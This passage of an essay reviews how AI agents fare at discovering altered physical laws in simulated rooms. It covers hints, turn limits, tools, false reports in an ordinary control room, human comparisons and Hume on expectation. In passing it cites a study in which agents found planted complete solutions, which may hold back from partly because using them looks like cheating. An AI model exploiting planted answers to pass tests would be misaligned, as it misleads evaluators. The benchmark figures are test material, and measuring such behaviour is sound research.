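The team chose this pair of runs as an illustration and doesn't say how often explorers ignored what they saw. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, measured something similar by planting complete solutions in the environments where agents were working on computing tasks. In one set of tasks, agents came across the solution in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but opened or used it in only 37 to 50 per cent. In another, the model gpt-oss-120b read in 97.5 per cent of runs that a certain command would return the full solution, but called the command in only 0.5 per cent. An agent might leave a planted solution alone because using it looks like cheating, a concern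 that doesn't arise with a rolling ball. However, when gpt-oss-120b reasoned more on the first set of tasks, it used 46 per cent of the solutions it discovered, up from 18 per cent, which suggests that some of the neglect came from too little reasoning.

### Hints, time and tools

The LongChang team varied Astra's conditions in three ways. In the guided version, the team told Astra in the prompt that the room might contain rules beyond ordinary physics, or none, asked it to identify and verify any it found, and gave it a clue specific to the scene. The number of runs with a discovery rose from 7 to 12 (28.6 per cent of runs), and Astra used about 31 turns instead of 39. In a rough calculation that treats the runs as independent, chance alone would produce a gap in discoveries this large about three times in ten.

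Even if the gain is real, its cause is unclear, because the task, the warning and the clue came together. Having no task may discourage inquiry. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave agents files from public-service scenarios without saying what to do, and most runs were idle. In about a third of the runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. Clues can also make a large difference. In *WorldAuditBench*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find a glitch planted in a three-dimensional world, such as a wall that people can walk through. In one group of worlds, Gemini 3.8 Flash found 33.3 per cent of the glitches when it had a worked example and a hint about the type of glitch, 31.0 per cent with only the hint, and 15.9 per cent with neither. If LongChang's clues work in the same way, a warning alone might have helped Astra much less.

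Astra still failed in 30 of 42 runs with all three aids, so most of its difficulty must be in working out the law rather than suspecting that there is one. Results from three further scenes, which a language model built from earlier ones, support this conclusion. Astra made no discoveries in any of them. In a scene with two altered laws, it recorded the red ball's drift and the green ball's occasional movements but did not find the timing rule behind either.

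Astra made 7 discoveries with a limit of 100 turns and 6 with a limit of 500. It stopped on its own after about 40 turns under either limit, so the comparison does not show what 500 turns of exploration could achieve.

Without the option of building tools, Astra made 2 discoveries, or 4.8 per cent. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six. When Astra could build tools, it built working apparatus in 11 of its 45 runs, counting the control scene, and the team doesn't say whether its discoveries with tools available came from those 11 runs. The two GLM models built working apparatus in every run but discovered nothing.

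### False reports from an ordinary room

An explorer can also report altered laws where there are none. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports from the control scene because they claimed an altered law or explained ordinary events without support. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each failed all three times, while Astra, Opus and three other models never failed.

In one of these reports, DeepSeek-Flash found that a ball travelled further on a grey tile and concluded that the tile had less friction, but the tile was only decorative. DeepSeek-Flash had given the ball equal pushes, but the ball was already moving before each one, so its speeds afterwards could have differed. Starting the ball from rest each time would have made the comparison fair.

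Such mistakes do little harm in LongChang's altered scenes, where an explorer is always right to suspect a strange law. They would do much more harm where strange laws are rare, because false reports could then outnumber true ones, as false alarms do when a source seldom switches. An explorer that never suspects a strange law avoids this problem but can't discover one either. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, had no control reports rejected and found no laws.

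Three runs in a single ordinary room are also a weak test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) warns that passing its own limited set of controls does not guarantee passing others. The design of *SciGame* (2026) would help, because it pairs each real law with an altered version that the agent investigates in the same way. Pairing each LongChang scene with an otherwise identical ordinary room would show whether an explorer that reports a northward force also reports one when the force is absent.

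### People looking for glitches

No human results exist for LongChang, and nobody appears to have published a reply or an independent retest. The closest human figures come from WorldAuditBench, where about ten doctoral students in computer science found 83.4 per cent of the planted glitches, compared with 42.3 per cent for Astra and 28.2 per cent for Opus 5. The gap was widest for glitches involving change over time, such as an object that disappears while the observer looks away. The students found 78.1 per cent of these and Astra found 12.5 per cent. The students had up to ten minutes per world and the models had 40 actions, so their opportunities to explore differed. The students and models were both told that there was a glitch and roughly what kind, so the benchmark tested how well they could search for one, not whether they would notice it unprompted.

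The glitch tests do help to show where models fail. Human raters judged that Astra's exploration had exposed the glitch in 68.1 per cent of the worlds, and Astra identified 62.1 per cent of those glitches. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds*, found a similar pattern with Gemini 4 Argon, which exposed the glitch in 85.0 per cent of the worlds but correctly reported only 61.3 per cent of those glitches. Both models missed more than a third of the glitches they had exposed, even though they were looking for them.

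Newer models may do better in LongChang's room. LongChang did not test the GPT-6.1 models, which took the top two places in all five areas of physics in *CaveBench* (2026), a set of questions about physical reasoning from observations. But CaveBench gives models the questions to answer, which tests a different skill from finding the questions themselves.

### Expectation as habit

Hume argued that people overlook how much their expectations depend on custom. They have seen one billiard ball set another moving so often that they imagine they could have predicted it on first arriving in the world. Someone with no experience would find no outcome stranger than any other. A ball that rolls north by itself is an anomaly only to someone who expects it to stay still, so noticing the anomaly depends on the same habits of expectation that Hume thought reason could not justify.

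Language models have already learned many such habits from text. Gemini 3.7 Flash could presumably have said that a ball at rest stays at rest, but this knowledge did not change what it did next. In Hume's account, custom produces expectations without reasoning, so a person can be surprised without deliberately checking anything. A language model, by contrast, may use its knowledge of how balls behave only when something in its current task calls for it.

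In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) think agents need curiosity built in. They call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions as it goes, chooses actions for what it can learn from them, and keeps what it learns after its current context ends. They argue that current language-model agents only vary what they sample from a fixed network.

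One of Astra's experiments suggests this is too sweeping. In the scene where balls swap colours, a red ball and a blue ball had collided twice. The first collision changed their colours and the second restored them. Either the balls were exchanging colours or each was flipping between red and blue. Astra then made two red balls collide, which would leave both red if they exchanged colours but turn both blue if they flipped. They stayed red. Astra seems to have chosen this experiment to distinguish the two explanations, although its weights never changed. Amayuelas and colleagues do leave open whether a model's processing of its context can perform some of the functions of learning.

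A more charitable reading of Gemini's behaviour is that it had only weak expectations about how the red ball would move. The room is obviously a simulation, and objects in games drift and bounce for many reasons, so Gemini may have seen the ball move and had no reason to think it mattered. Researchers could test this by pausing a run and asking a copy of the model what it expects the ball to do next, leaving the original undisturbed.

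Elsewhere in the *Enquiry*, Hume compares two reactions to a stopped watch. A peasant says only that watches often go wrong, while a watchmaker suspects a speck of dust in the works. Astra reacted to the moving ball more like the watchmaker. But the habit of looking for hidden causes also comes from experience, and it led DeepSeek-Flash to suspect a grey tile that did nothing.
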